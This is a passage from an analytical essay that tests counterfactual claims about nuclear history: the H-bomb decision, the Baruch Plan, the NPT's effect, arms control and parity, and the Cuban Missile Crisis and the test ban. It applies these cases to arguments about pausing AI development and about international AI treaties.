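q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₂.

If r₁ is 1 per cent and r₂ is 5 per cent, the total lies between 1 and 5 per cent whatever q is, so people who disagree about Soviet physics can still agree that the risk was small. If r₂ is instead 50 per cent, the total is about 11 per cent when q is 0.8 and about 40 per cent when q is 0.2, so the argument depends almost entirely on q, which nobody knows.

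York needed the risk to be small because the benefit he hoped for was unlikely. Restraint might have delayed the superbomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, who were more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been. York thought the delay had "much less than an even chance" of leading to an agreement, but that the possibility was worth a small risk. For example, a 10 per cent chance of an agreement would outweigh a 2 per cent chance of disaster if the disaster was less than five times as bad as the agreement was good.

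York's two hypothetical worlds differ in how fast the Soviet Union develops the hydrogen bomb, but they share the same assumptions about American speed and American politics. His method therefore protects his argument only against disagreement about Soviet speed.

### How much Soviet designers learned from American tests

York expected a delay in the most probable world for two reasons. Mike had shown Soviet physicists that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues to the design. The physicist Hans Bethe supports the second reason in Hirsch and Mathews (1990), *The H-Bomb*. The successful American design compressed the fusion fuel very strongly, which left unusual heavy isotopes in the debris. British scientists told Bethe they had learned about compression from the debris of the Soviet test of 1955. Bethe thought Soviet scientists had probably learned the same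 thing from Mike, but admitted he could not prove it.

Soviet accounts have made this less likely. Andrei Sakharov, the leading Soviet designer, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to analyse after the Mike test, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain. The historian David Holloway reports in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design laboratory, denied that fallout had helped. Soviet methods for analysing it were not yet good enough.

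Soviet scientists already had an important clue from espionage. Hirsch and Mathews call the hydrogen bomb secrets that the spy Klaus Fuchs knew "worse than worthless", because the design he knew about would not have worked. But according to Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, the papers Fuchs handed over in March 1948 also described an igniter in which radiation from an atomic bomb compressed a second stage. The successful American design later used compression by radiation on a much larger scale. In January 1949 Sakharov mentioned using an extra atomic charge to compress the fuel.

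This weakens the case for a long Soviet delay but doesn't eliminate it. Sakharov did not return to the idea for five years, by which time the Americans had tested Mike. Knowing that a large explosion was possible may have encouraged Soviet physicists to look again, even if they learned nothing from the debris. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* treats the origin of the successful Soviet design as a puzzle. A Soviet superbomb in 1957 or 1958 is therefore possible, but "most probable" is too strong. York's conclusion about security still holds because he also reached it for the case in which the Soviets had a superbomb in 1955.

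### How fast the United States could have caught up

York's estimate of the American response is open to more doubt. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, Bethe (1989) describes how calculations in 1950 discredited the design that Teller had been promoting the year before. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found that it would need an extraordinary amount of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. Reactors could make a kilogram of tritium only by giving up about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Further calculations by Ulam and Fermi suggested that the fusion reaction would die out even if something started it.

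Teller and Ulam found the successful design early in 1951. In a secret memorandum that Hirsch and Mathews obtained, Bethe attributed this to "a series of accidents". One accident was that designers preparing a 1951 test called George had happened to choose radiation to carry energy to the fusion fuel. Teller developed this into the new design. George was part of the response to the Soviet atomic bomb, and a government that had renounced the Super might not have run the test. Theoretical work would have continued, but Bethe thought the calculations of 1950 alone would have led nearly every scientist to give up.

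So York's programme of 1953 might have started without the crucial idea and taken longer than 33 months to find it. If it had taken five years, the American superbomb would have come in August 1958, almost three years after the Soviet one in the worst plausible world. In that time the Soviet Union could have built a substantial number of weapons. York's conclusion would then depend mainly on the American atomic stockpile, which was probably still large enough for deterrence, though by a smaller margin than his dates imply.

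Teller, by contrast, testified in 1954 that the discovery had not been particularly difficult, and that the United States might have had the bomb by 1947 if people like Fermi and Bethe had pursued it after the war. If he was right, an American programme in 1953 would have succeeded quickly, but Soviet physicists might also have found the answer without Mike. York's most probable world depends on the discovery being hard for Soviet scientists and fairly easy for American ones. American computers and the booster tests justify some of this difference, but perhaps not all of it.

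### Whether restraint could have lasted

York's branches also require the United States to hold back from January 1950 until August 1953, even though the Korean War began in June 1950. In *Lecture by Herbert F. York* (2007), York says that the war made a crash programme "absolutely inevitable". He was describing what followed Truman's actual decision, but the pressure would have been much the same if Truman had decided the other way. The war would probably have ended the restraint, so the branches have a cotenability problem.

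If American restraint had ended late in 1950, the American superbomb might have arrived about a year later than it did, still well ahead of the Soviet one. The danger to American security would have been even smaller than York thought. But there would have been almost no chance of delaying the weapon until Eisenhower and Khrushchev could negotiate about it.

The scientists' opposition might not have lasted either. In *In Any Light*, Galison and Bernstein (1989) argue that the scientists did not form two fixed camps, as is usually assumed. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the Super during the war and opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945. Fermi was urging that work again by early 1947, and Oppenheimer and Conant endorsed it, with some doubts, until September 1949. Lawrence opposed the weapon in 1945 but was campaigning for it in 1949.

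At his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer said he could not imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known in 1949 what it knew by early 1951. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that he also denied that the opposition had been permanent, but conceded that the annex he had signed opposed the programme itself.

Bundy thinks York is right about the technology but wrong about the politics, because any president would have suffered severe damage if the United States had chosen to hold back and the Soviet Union had then seemed to break through. York knew in hindsight that Joe 4 would come in August 1953 and would not be a superbomb, whereas Truman had to allow for a Soviet superbomb in 1952. York's evidence therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that restraint would have been safe than to the claim that Truman should have known it.

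### Whether the Soviet Union would have held back too

York's argument about security doesn't depend on the Soviet Union matching American restraint, since both of his scenarios assume that it would not. Oppenheimer and Conant hoped that the Soviet Union would follow the American example. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, talked to both men and could not understand why they expected this. Bundy finds that neither of them ever gave a solid reason.

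Goncharov's account of the Soviet archives makes it look even less likely that American restraint would have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The Soviet government formally ordered work on the bomb in June 1948, more than a year before its first atomic test and nineteen months before Truman's announcement. York had dated the Soviet high-priority programme to late 1949 or early 1950. The project was therefore already running when Truman made his announcement, and its scientists had begun to produce their own ideas. Sakharov thought of the "Layer Cake", the design used in Joe 4, in the autumn of 1948.

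The 1948 order followed the papers from Fuchs, which Soviet leaders took as evidence of major American progress on the superbomb, although the American effort was small and mostly theoretical. This suggests that Soviet decisions did respond to what the leaders believed the Americans were doing, which mildly supports the idea that they might have returned American restraint. But they would have had to believe that the United States was holding back. In York's counterfactual, the United States would still have been testing boosters and studying fusion, and suspicious readers of intelligence reports could easily have mistaken this work for a secret superbomb program.

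Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen an American decision to give up the weapon as either a trick or a sign of weakness or stupidity, and would have pressed ahead in either case. He later became the best-known Soviet dissident and had no reason to flatter Stalin's government, so his judgement deserves a good deal of weight for 1950, although he was then a young physicist with no part in Stalin's decisions. It is weaker evidence about the period after Stalin's death in March 1953, and York's hopes rested on that period.

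*Sakharov's H-bomb* notes that he also dismissed Fermi and Rabi's proposal. But their proposal did not depend on setting an example. Bundy develops it into a ban on thermonuclear tests, under which each side could have continued theoretical work and fallout would have revealed a violation. Neither side could be sure it had a working superbomb without testing one, so a government that didn't trust the other could still have accepted the ban. Stalin might well have refused, and Bundy does not claim otherwise. But nobody made the offer, and there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain the idea further.

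### "If we hold back, they will not"

Politicians now apply Truman's argument to AI. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He asked whether China would pause too, and worried that if it did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

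To meet York's standard, someone making this argument would have to say what the United States would stop doing and what it would continue. They would then have to date China's progress in a probable case and in a worst plausible one, estimate how soon Americans would notice they had fallen behind and how long they would take to catch up, and explain what China could do to them in the meantime. Vance supplied only the premise that China might carry on, which York would have granted at the start, and a very bad outcome, without the steps between them. That is understandable in an interview, but whether the argument works depends on those steps.

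Suppose the United States leads by four months and stops training more capable models for six months, while continuing to use the ones it has. If China keeps up its full pace, it is two months ahead when the pause ends. If it slows to half pace because it has less American work to copy, the United States is still one month ahead. After a three-year pause, China would be 32 months ahead at full pace and 14 months ahead at half pace.

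York could dismiss a lead of a few months because building a stockpile takes years. A developer can copy a finished AI model almost immediately, so a short lead might matter more. China's shortage of chips would limit how many copies it could run, which gives the United States something like the production advantage York relied on. But a secret training run, unlike a hydrogen bomb test, leaves no fallout, so Americans might not learn straight away that they had lost the lead.

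The closest counterpart to the stock of atomic bombs is the American nuclear arsenal, which would still deter an attack unless AI could disable it, as Bessent fears it could. If the nuclear specialists who doubt that are right, a six-month pause looks tolerable even if China ignores it. A pause of several years that only the United States observed would be much harder to defend on these grounds. To show that even six months would be too dangerous, Vance would need evidence that a lead of about two months could become permanent, and China's refusal to pause doesn't provide it.

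## Whether nuclear arms control could have come sooner and whether it worked

In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs and put the dangerous parts of the atomic industry under an international body. The Soviet Union refused, and the two countries did not agree to limit their nuclear arsenals until 1972. One common reading is that international control was bound to fail in 1946, an inevitability claim that people use to argue that an international authority for AI is a fantasy. Another is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 stopped nuclear weapons from spreading widely, a necessity claim that people use to argue that treaties on dangerous technology work.

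### What the Baruch Plan offered

The American offer began as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group of experts led by Robert Oppenheimer drafted for the State Department in March 1946. They thought inspectors alone could not stop a government from hiding bomb work inside a civilian programme, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The Authority would spread these plants among several countries so that no government would gain a decisive lead if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would rely more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

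Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. In his speech to the UN on 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said no great power should be able to veto that punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working.

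The order of these steps mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that a survey of Soviet resources came first, so the United States could have learned where Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the plan. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the United States was asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, before the United States decided whether to continue the game.

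Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and it would have had to destroy them before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

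At the end of December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals then failed because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

### Whether another plan could have succeeded

Baruch's quarrel over the veto looks like an avoidable mistake. Critics at the time pointed out that a veto would not protect a violator, because other countries could still go to war against it. Baruch also changed the plan partly out of vanity, having refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. One could therefore argue that a better negotiator with the original report could have reached an agreement. This counterfactual requires only a minimal rewrite of history, since Truman could easily have appointed somebody else.

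Zaidi and Dafoe think this would not have been enough. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that if one cause had been removed, others would still have produced it. They find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have satisfied one side without threatening the other, because inspections thorough enough to find a secret bomb factory would also have shown American bombers where to strike. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to trade it away. OSTI's *international control*, part of an official American history, adds that Washington was rapidly demobilising its troops and relied on the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe.

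Stalin was probably the largest obstacle to earlier nuclear arms control. He started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables showing that he approved a proposal for international inspection bodies in November 1946. His approval is weak evidence of a missed opportunity, because the proposal placed these bodies within the Security Council system, and a Soviet scientific adviser had recently warned that the country looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

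Zaidi and Dafoe list five "distant counterfactuals" that might have led to international control. The table adds the size of each change and the obstacles that would have remained.

| Change | Size of the rewrite | What would still have stood in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Soviet Union accepts a junior position, perhaps because Stalin dies in autumn 1945 | Small for the death itself, since he was 66 and fell ill that October | His successors would have had to admit inspectors and trust the United States to disarm last |
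| Fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia | Large, because the armies were already in place | The danger that inspections would expose military targets |
| Equal conventional and nuclear forces | Very large, because the Soviet Union was three years from its first test | Inspection, and the fear of cheating |
| Leaders on both sides far more worried about a long arms race | Large, because it changes how two governments thought | The fear of cheating |
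| The United States stops the Soviet programme by force or threats | Large, because the American public was tired of war | A possible Soviet invasion of western Europe |

Only an earlier death for Stalin comes close to a minimal rewrite of history, and the historian who suggested it claimed only that Stalin's successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course". Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the bomb project, would have been among them. Even an accommodating Soviet government might have balked at letting an international body own its uranium mines.

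This is good evidence, though not quite proof, that full international control would have failed under any design on offer in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe's own cautions are in tension with the word "overdetermined". They treat the period as a single observation, in which one large shock could have produced a different outcome, and they note that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

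The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that no agreement of any kind was possible. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) contrasts the Baruch Plan with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a much weaker body created in 1957, and suggests that partial enforcement may be more feasible than a monopoly. But the partial measures that later succeeded mostly kept the bomb from countries that did not have it. In 1946 the Soviet Union was one of those countries, and it could become a partner in stopping the bomb's spread only after it had built its own.

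### Kennedy's forecast

The NPT grew out of a UN resolution that Ireland proposed in 1961. At the time, most observers expected the number of nuclear powers to rise very quickly, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them when he spoke. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

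Under the treaty, which took effect in 1970, the first five nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, and the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. One could easily subtract the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons from Kennedy's numbers and credit the treaty with preventing between six and sixteen new nuclear powers. Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015) says with similar confidence that the NPT has proved that multilateral agreements can make the world safer.

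This assumes that Kennedy's forecast describes what would have happened without the treaty, but the forecast may have been too high anyway. Three countries had joined the United States as nuclear powers in the 18 years before Kennedy spoke, or one every six years. At that pace there would have been six nuclear powers by 1975. There were seven, if we count Israel, which had never admitted to having the bomb, and India, which had tested one in 1974. The spread of nuclear weapons had not slowed down, yet Kennedy's forecast was still at least twice the actual number.

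Kennedy was also arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he had it in mind when he added "unless we are successful" to one version of the forecast. A warning like this can help prevent what it predicts by frightening governments into taking measures against it, and the NPT was only one of those measures.

The same simple calculation does suggest that the spread of nuclear weapons slowed later. At one new nuclear power every six years, there would now be 14 or 15 instead of nine, or ten counting South Africa, which dismantled its bombs around 1990. The slowdown is smaller than Kennedy's forecast implies, and a constant pace is also a crude guide. The countries best able to build a bomb tended to build one early, so the pace might have fallen without any treaty.

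### Estimating the treaty's effect

Supporters of the treaty can cite *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American think tank CSIS, which notes that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and South Africa joined only after giving up its bombs. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes as members.

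States that do not want the bomb lose little by joining the treaty, so members would be less likely than non-members to start weapons programmes even if the treaty had no effect. Suppose that 80 of 100 states do not want the bomb and 20 do. All 80 join, along with five of the 20. Whether or not it joins, a state that wants the bomb has a 40 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme, and a state that does not want it has a 1 per cent chance. On average, 2.8 of the 85 members, or about 3 per cent, start a programme, compared with 40 per cent of the 15 non-members. The treaty appears to cut the risk by a factor of about 12, although it has no effect in this example.

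Rodriguez (2019), in *Will the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons affect nuclear deproliferation*, faces a similar problem with a newer treaty, which bans nuclear weapons outright. The treaty's supporters are mostly low- and middle-income countries, few of which would be likely to build a bomb even without the treaty.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this bias in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They could not directly observe how much each government wanted the bomb, so they estimated states' preferences from their wider records of joining treaties. They found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than non-members with similar preferences, and concluded that the treaty had played an important part in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

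This method is clearly better than comparing all members with all non-members, but a government's general attitude to treaties is only a rough guide to its interest in the bomb. A country may sign treaties readily and still want nuclear weapons because it has a dangerous neighbour. Or it may decide against the bomb first and join the treaty afterwards, in which case joining did not cause the decision.

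Other researchers disagree about the effect. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports Fuhrmann and Lupu's summary of 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no link. It also asks whether statistics can answer the question at all. Doubt is reasonable because only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined, and the first three have the bomb. The treaty may also have affected states outside it, for example by making suppliers more careful about whom they sold reactors to. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss part of its effect.

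### Alliances, pressure and cost

*Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) attributes the spread of nuclear weapons mainly to security concerns. In its theory, a state builds the bomb only if it faces a serious threat that no ally reliably covers and its enemies cannot easily stop it by attacking first. Few states have ever met both conditions. Many of the countries that could have built a bomb in the 1960s, including West Germany, Italy, Japan and Canada, were already under American protection. On this account, the number of nuclear powers might have stayed low even without a treaty.

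Cost also mattered. Sweden worked on a bomb in the 1950s, but its armed forces came to see that it would use up money they wanted for aircraft and other conventional weapons. Sweden had largely abandoned the idea before it signed the NPT in 1968, so the treaty is very unlikely to have caused that decision, although it may have made it harder to reverse.

Taiwan and South Korea are better tests, because both worked towards a bomb in the 1970s while they were members of the treaty or about to join it. The United States made them stop by threatening to withdraw the support their security depended on. The treaty would probably have failed in both cases without this pressure, but international inspections helped to raise the alarm about Taiwan, and Washington could hold both governments to the promise they made under the treaty. Without these advantages, American pressure might have come later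 or met more resistance.

If a programme stopped only because inspectors noticed it and an ally then threatened to leave, the inspections and the threat were both necessary, so there may be no good answer to how much of the credit belongs to the NPT. The evidence supports the modest claim that the treaty prevented or delayed some weapons programmes, mainly where a powerful country was willing to enforce it, but not the claim that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers without it.

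### Whether arms limitation needed parity

In June 1946 the Soviet Union was too far behind to accept limits on nuclear weapons that would have kept it behind. Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, applies this explanation to the Cold War more generally. He says agreements to limit arms had to wait until the 1970s because the Soviet Union did not feel ready to discuss them until it had caught up with the United States in strategic forces.

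The dates fit this claim if it covers only limits on existing arsenals.

| Agreement or proposal | Nuclear balance at the time | What it limited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | The United States had more than six times as many warheads | Where countries could test |
| American proposal for a freeze, 1964 | The United States was far ahead | Numbers and types of long-range weapons; Moscow refused |
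| NPT, 1968 | The Soviet Union was behind but catching up quickly | Other countries' weapons |
| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | The Soviet Union had more long-range missiles, the United States more than twice as many strategic warheads | Missile launchers and missile defences |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | The Soviet Union had more of the missiles concerned | Banned the whole class |
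| START, 1991 | Roughly equal | Warheads and the missiles and bombers that carried them |

The best evidence for Ferguson is that in 1964, while Moscow was behind, it rejected a direct offer to stop the arms race. Yet in July 1968 it agreed to hold talks, although it still had fewer long-range missiles than the United States. Seeing that they were about to catch up seems to have been enough for Soviet leaders.

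"Parity" can also mean that each side can destroy the other, regardless of which has more weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give much the same account as Ferguson but say that most of the American advantage disappeared from the early 1960s. The Soviet Union then had only a few missiles that could reach America, so their dating makes sense only if a handful of surviving weapons was enough to deter an attack. By that definition, parity came years before the first limits, so something other than a lack of parity must explain the delay.

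Satellites may be part of the explanation. By the late 1960s each side could use them to count the other's missile launchers, which removed much of the inspection problem that had troubled negotiators in 1946. Satellites were not enough by themselves, since both countries already had them when Moscow refused the freeze in 1964. But satellites and parity arrived so close together that SALT I can't show whether parity would have been enough alone.

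Outside the Cold War, arms limitation has not always needed parity. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit on battleship tonnage that was three-fifths of the limit for Britain or the United States. But in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave, partly because it resented the ratio, which suggests that an unequal agreement may not last.

### Ferguson's argument about China

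Ferguson argues that China needs to discuss limits on AI now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American cyberattack. He does not conclude that an agreement must wait for China to catch up. He compares the present with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, but thinks Truman showed much more restraint than American leaders do today.

His own comparison makes this argument doubtful. The Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable in those years too, and some American generals and commentators openly favoured attacking it before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war. Stalin responded by building a bomb as fast as he could. Truman's restraint might explain why the Soviet Union could safely wait, but if the United States had been more threatening, Stalin could equally have hurried even more.

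Ferguson also warns that fear of an American attack might lead China to take control of Taiwan, where a single company makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. So the same vulnerability is supposed to make China both more willing to negotiate and more tempted to act first. Both are possible, but we cannot predict which from the fact that China is behind. At most, it shows that China would have something to gain from talks.

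The history supports Ferguson's proposal better than his argument for it. He wants the United States and China to stop other countries and groups from acquiring models as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit serious flaws in software. This resembles the NPT more than SALT I, because it would not require China to accept a permanent limit below the American one. The superpowers were still unequal when they signed the NPT, but both had possessed nuclear weapons for almost twenty years. Ferguson says that in June 2026 China had no such model. Until China has one, it could see the proposal much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

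### How writers on AI use these cases

Of the 43 works Hatz reviewed, earlier ones often concentrate on the 1940s, while more recent ones tend to look at the IAEA, the NPT and later arms treaties. Hatz suggests that this shift reflects the rapid development of AI, and warns that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

Researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, but Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. They also propose an "NPT+", which would allow a limited spread of advanced AI, with rules for its use and a way to share its benefits. Many writers consider an IAEA for AI, but most stress the model's limits, such as the agency's trouble enforcing its rules.

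A warning drawn from the Baruch Plan is useful only if the writer is right about why the plan failed. Boudreaux and colleagues say that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and they advise against AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. This suggests that a fairer plan would have had a better chance. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, a fairer plan would very probably have failed too, which is a much less encouraging lesson for anyone designing an AI treaty.

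The review is also a biased sample of opinion about the comparison, because Hatz left out works that made no recommendations about AI. A researcher who studied the Baruch Plan and decided that it held no lessons for AI would probably not appear among the 43.

Some of the lessons depend very little on what would have happened without a treaty. Sastry and colleagues compare the advanced chips used to train AI with the uranium and plutonium in a bomb. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one of those materials, whatever the NPT achieved, so controlling them is an obvious way to control the weapon. How well the comparison with chips holds depends on facts about AI. A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced chips, which supports it. But chips give off no radiation that would help inspectors find them, and anyone who obtains a copy of a finished model can use it without the chips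 that trained it.

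## Whether arms control needed the Cuban Missile Crisis

Parity and satellites are one explanation for why the superpowers began to limit their weapons when they did. A more popular explanation is that the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed sites in Cuba where Soviet troops were installing nuclear missiles. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and the crisis ended after thirteen days when Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Allison, 2022), Kennedy privately put the risk of nuclear war at between one in three and even. The following summer the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear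 tests everywhere except underground.

*Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary on AI from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, says that governments knew the danger of nuclear weapons but agreed on effective treaties only after twenty years of escalation and a "near-miss" over Cuba. This is a necessity claim. The commentary uses it to urge governments to act on AI before the danger becomes undeniable. Like Cooper's appeal to Hiroshima, that argument needs only the weaker premise that governments tend to wait.

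### Which treaties were effective

If the effective treaties are those of 1968 and 1972, the crisis is a distant cause, with many events in between. If the claim refers to the 1963 treaty, the connection is closer, but that treaty was less effective. The Nuclear Museum quotes the State Department's admission that the 1963 treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons". Burr and Montford (2003) go further in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, saying that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

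The treaty was more successful as a public health measure. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. A 2001 US government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. The three countries that signed in 1963 stopped testing in the atmosphere, though France and China continued for years.

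In December 1959, almost three years before the crisis, twelve countries, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty. It banned military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica and let the signatories inspect each other's stations. The claim that arms control needed the crisis is therefore false if read literally. But neither superpower had any weapons in Antarctica to give up. The claim is more interesting if it covers only treaties that stopped governments from doing something they were already doing. The 1963 test ban was the first such treaty between the superpowers.

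### The test ban before Cuba

The superpowers had been negotiating about nuclear tests for four years when the crisis began. The dates below come from Burr and Montford, Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, and the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 1957 | Moscow accepts on-site inspections in principle but names no number |
| Summer and autumn 1958 | Scientists from both sides agree on how to detect tests, talks open in Geneva, and testing stops |
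| February 1960 | Washington proposes a ban in phases, starting with atmospheric tests, and Moscow refuses |
| Spring 1960 | Negotiators agree on the outline of a wider ban |
| May 1960 | The Soviet Union shoots down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit collapses |
| September 1961 | Moscow resumes testing during the Berlin crisis, and Washington follows |
| August 1962 | Washington and London offer a limited ban as an alternative to a comprehensive one |
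| October 1962 | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| December 1962 to March 1963 | The two sides argue about the number of inspections |
| June 1963 | Kennedy calls for better relations in a speech at American University, and the two governments sign the hotline agreement |
| July and August 1963 | Negotiators finish the limited treaty in ten days, and ministers sign it on 5 August |

Inspection was the main obstacle throughout. The scientists who met in 1958 thought that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The United States also wanted to send inspectors to the site of any suspicious tremor to check whether it was a test or an earthquake. Moscow feared spying, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that spies might have exposed the Soviet Union's wildly exaggerated claims about how many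 weapons it could deliver. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Those claims had fed the American fear of a missile gap, and the need to hide the exaggeration made a treaty harder to reach.

Even so, the two sides came close to a test ban in the spring of 1960. They had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend for a time. The leaders had only to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension when they met in Paris. Then the Soviet Union shot down the U-2 two weeks before the Paris summit.

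Removing that incident requires only a minimal rewrite, because Eisenhower could have cancelled the flight. A treaty might then have followed more than two years before the missile crisis. Calling that outcome probable would go too far, because the number of inspections, among other issues, was still unsettled, and negotiators never did agree on it. But this is a realistic path to a test ban without the missile crisis, and one such path is enough to refute the claim that the crisis was strictly necessary.

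The earlier crises also count against the general principle that crises lead to arms control. The U-2 affair ended the best chance of a treaty, and the moratorium on testing broke down during the confrontation over Berlin. Anyone who attributes the test ban treaty to the fright of 1962 needs to explain why that crisis helped when the earlier two set the ban back. It may have helped because it was much more dangerous, but then the lesson is about extreme danger and not about crises in general.

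### Tracing the process

Political scientists call the method for answering such questions process tracing. The researcher breaks the path from the supposed cause to the result into steps, works out what evidence each step should have left in letters, minutes and drafts, and looks for it. Stephen Van Evera named two of the standard tests. In a hoop test, the researcher looks for evidence that would almost certainly exist if the explanation were true. Its absence nearly rules the explanation out, but finding it proves little. Smoking-gun evidence would be very surprising if the explanation were false, so finding it is strong support, while failing to find it does little to weaken the explanation.

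The claim that the crisis created the limited treaty fails a hoop test, a check that a claim must pass to be true, because the idea was already in circulation before October 1962. The United States had proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in 1959, 1961 and 1962. When the negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963, the Soviet side accepted the text that Washington and London had drafted the previous August, except for a clause that allowed peaceful nuclear explosions and a procedure for leaving the treaty. Within two days, the Americans gave up the clause on peaceful explosions in exchange for keeping a withdrawal procedure.

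The crisis might still have created the will to sign. As it ended, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he wanted to continue discussing a ban on nuclear weapons, and Kennedy replied that perhaps they could now make real progress. These letters are only weak evidence that the crisis changed their minds, because the two men had already been writing to each other about a test ban before it. Suppose they would have sent such letters 95 times in 100 if the crisis had made them keener on a treaty, and 60 times in 100 if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, which would raise an undecided reader's confidence that the crisis made them keener from 50 per cent to 61 per cent.

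Their next actions fit less well with the crisis having had a strong effect. Khrushchev told Kennedy in December that he would accept an American offer of two to four inspections a year. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, said he had mentioned eight to ten in an informal conversation without an interpreter. The two governments spent the winter on this misunderstanding. Khrushchev still refused to consider a limited ban until the late spring of 1963, more than six months after the crisis. Burr and Montford argue that secret messages between the leaders, followed by Kennedy's speech in June, broke the deadlock. The memory of Cuba was probably one of several influences on that speech.

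Other reasons for a treaty had grown stronger in the meantime. Kennedy wanted to stop China from getting the bomb, or at least to isolate it if it tested one. Soviet leaders worried that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons, and Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator in Moscow, thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty against the Chinese. Both superpowers had also just finished test series, with more than 200 explosions in 1961 and 1962, so a pause in atmospheric testing hindered their weapons designers less than it would have two years earlier. The crisis may have helped bring about the treaty partly by worsening the Soviet quarrel with China, since Beijing attacked Khrushchev for backing down over Cuba, but that quarrel was already several years old.

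The crisis did little to determine the treaty's form. The treaty was limited because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and that dispute continued unchanged after the crisis. At the opening meeting in July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered the previous December.

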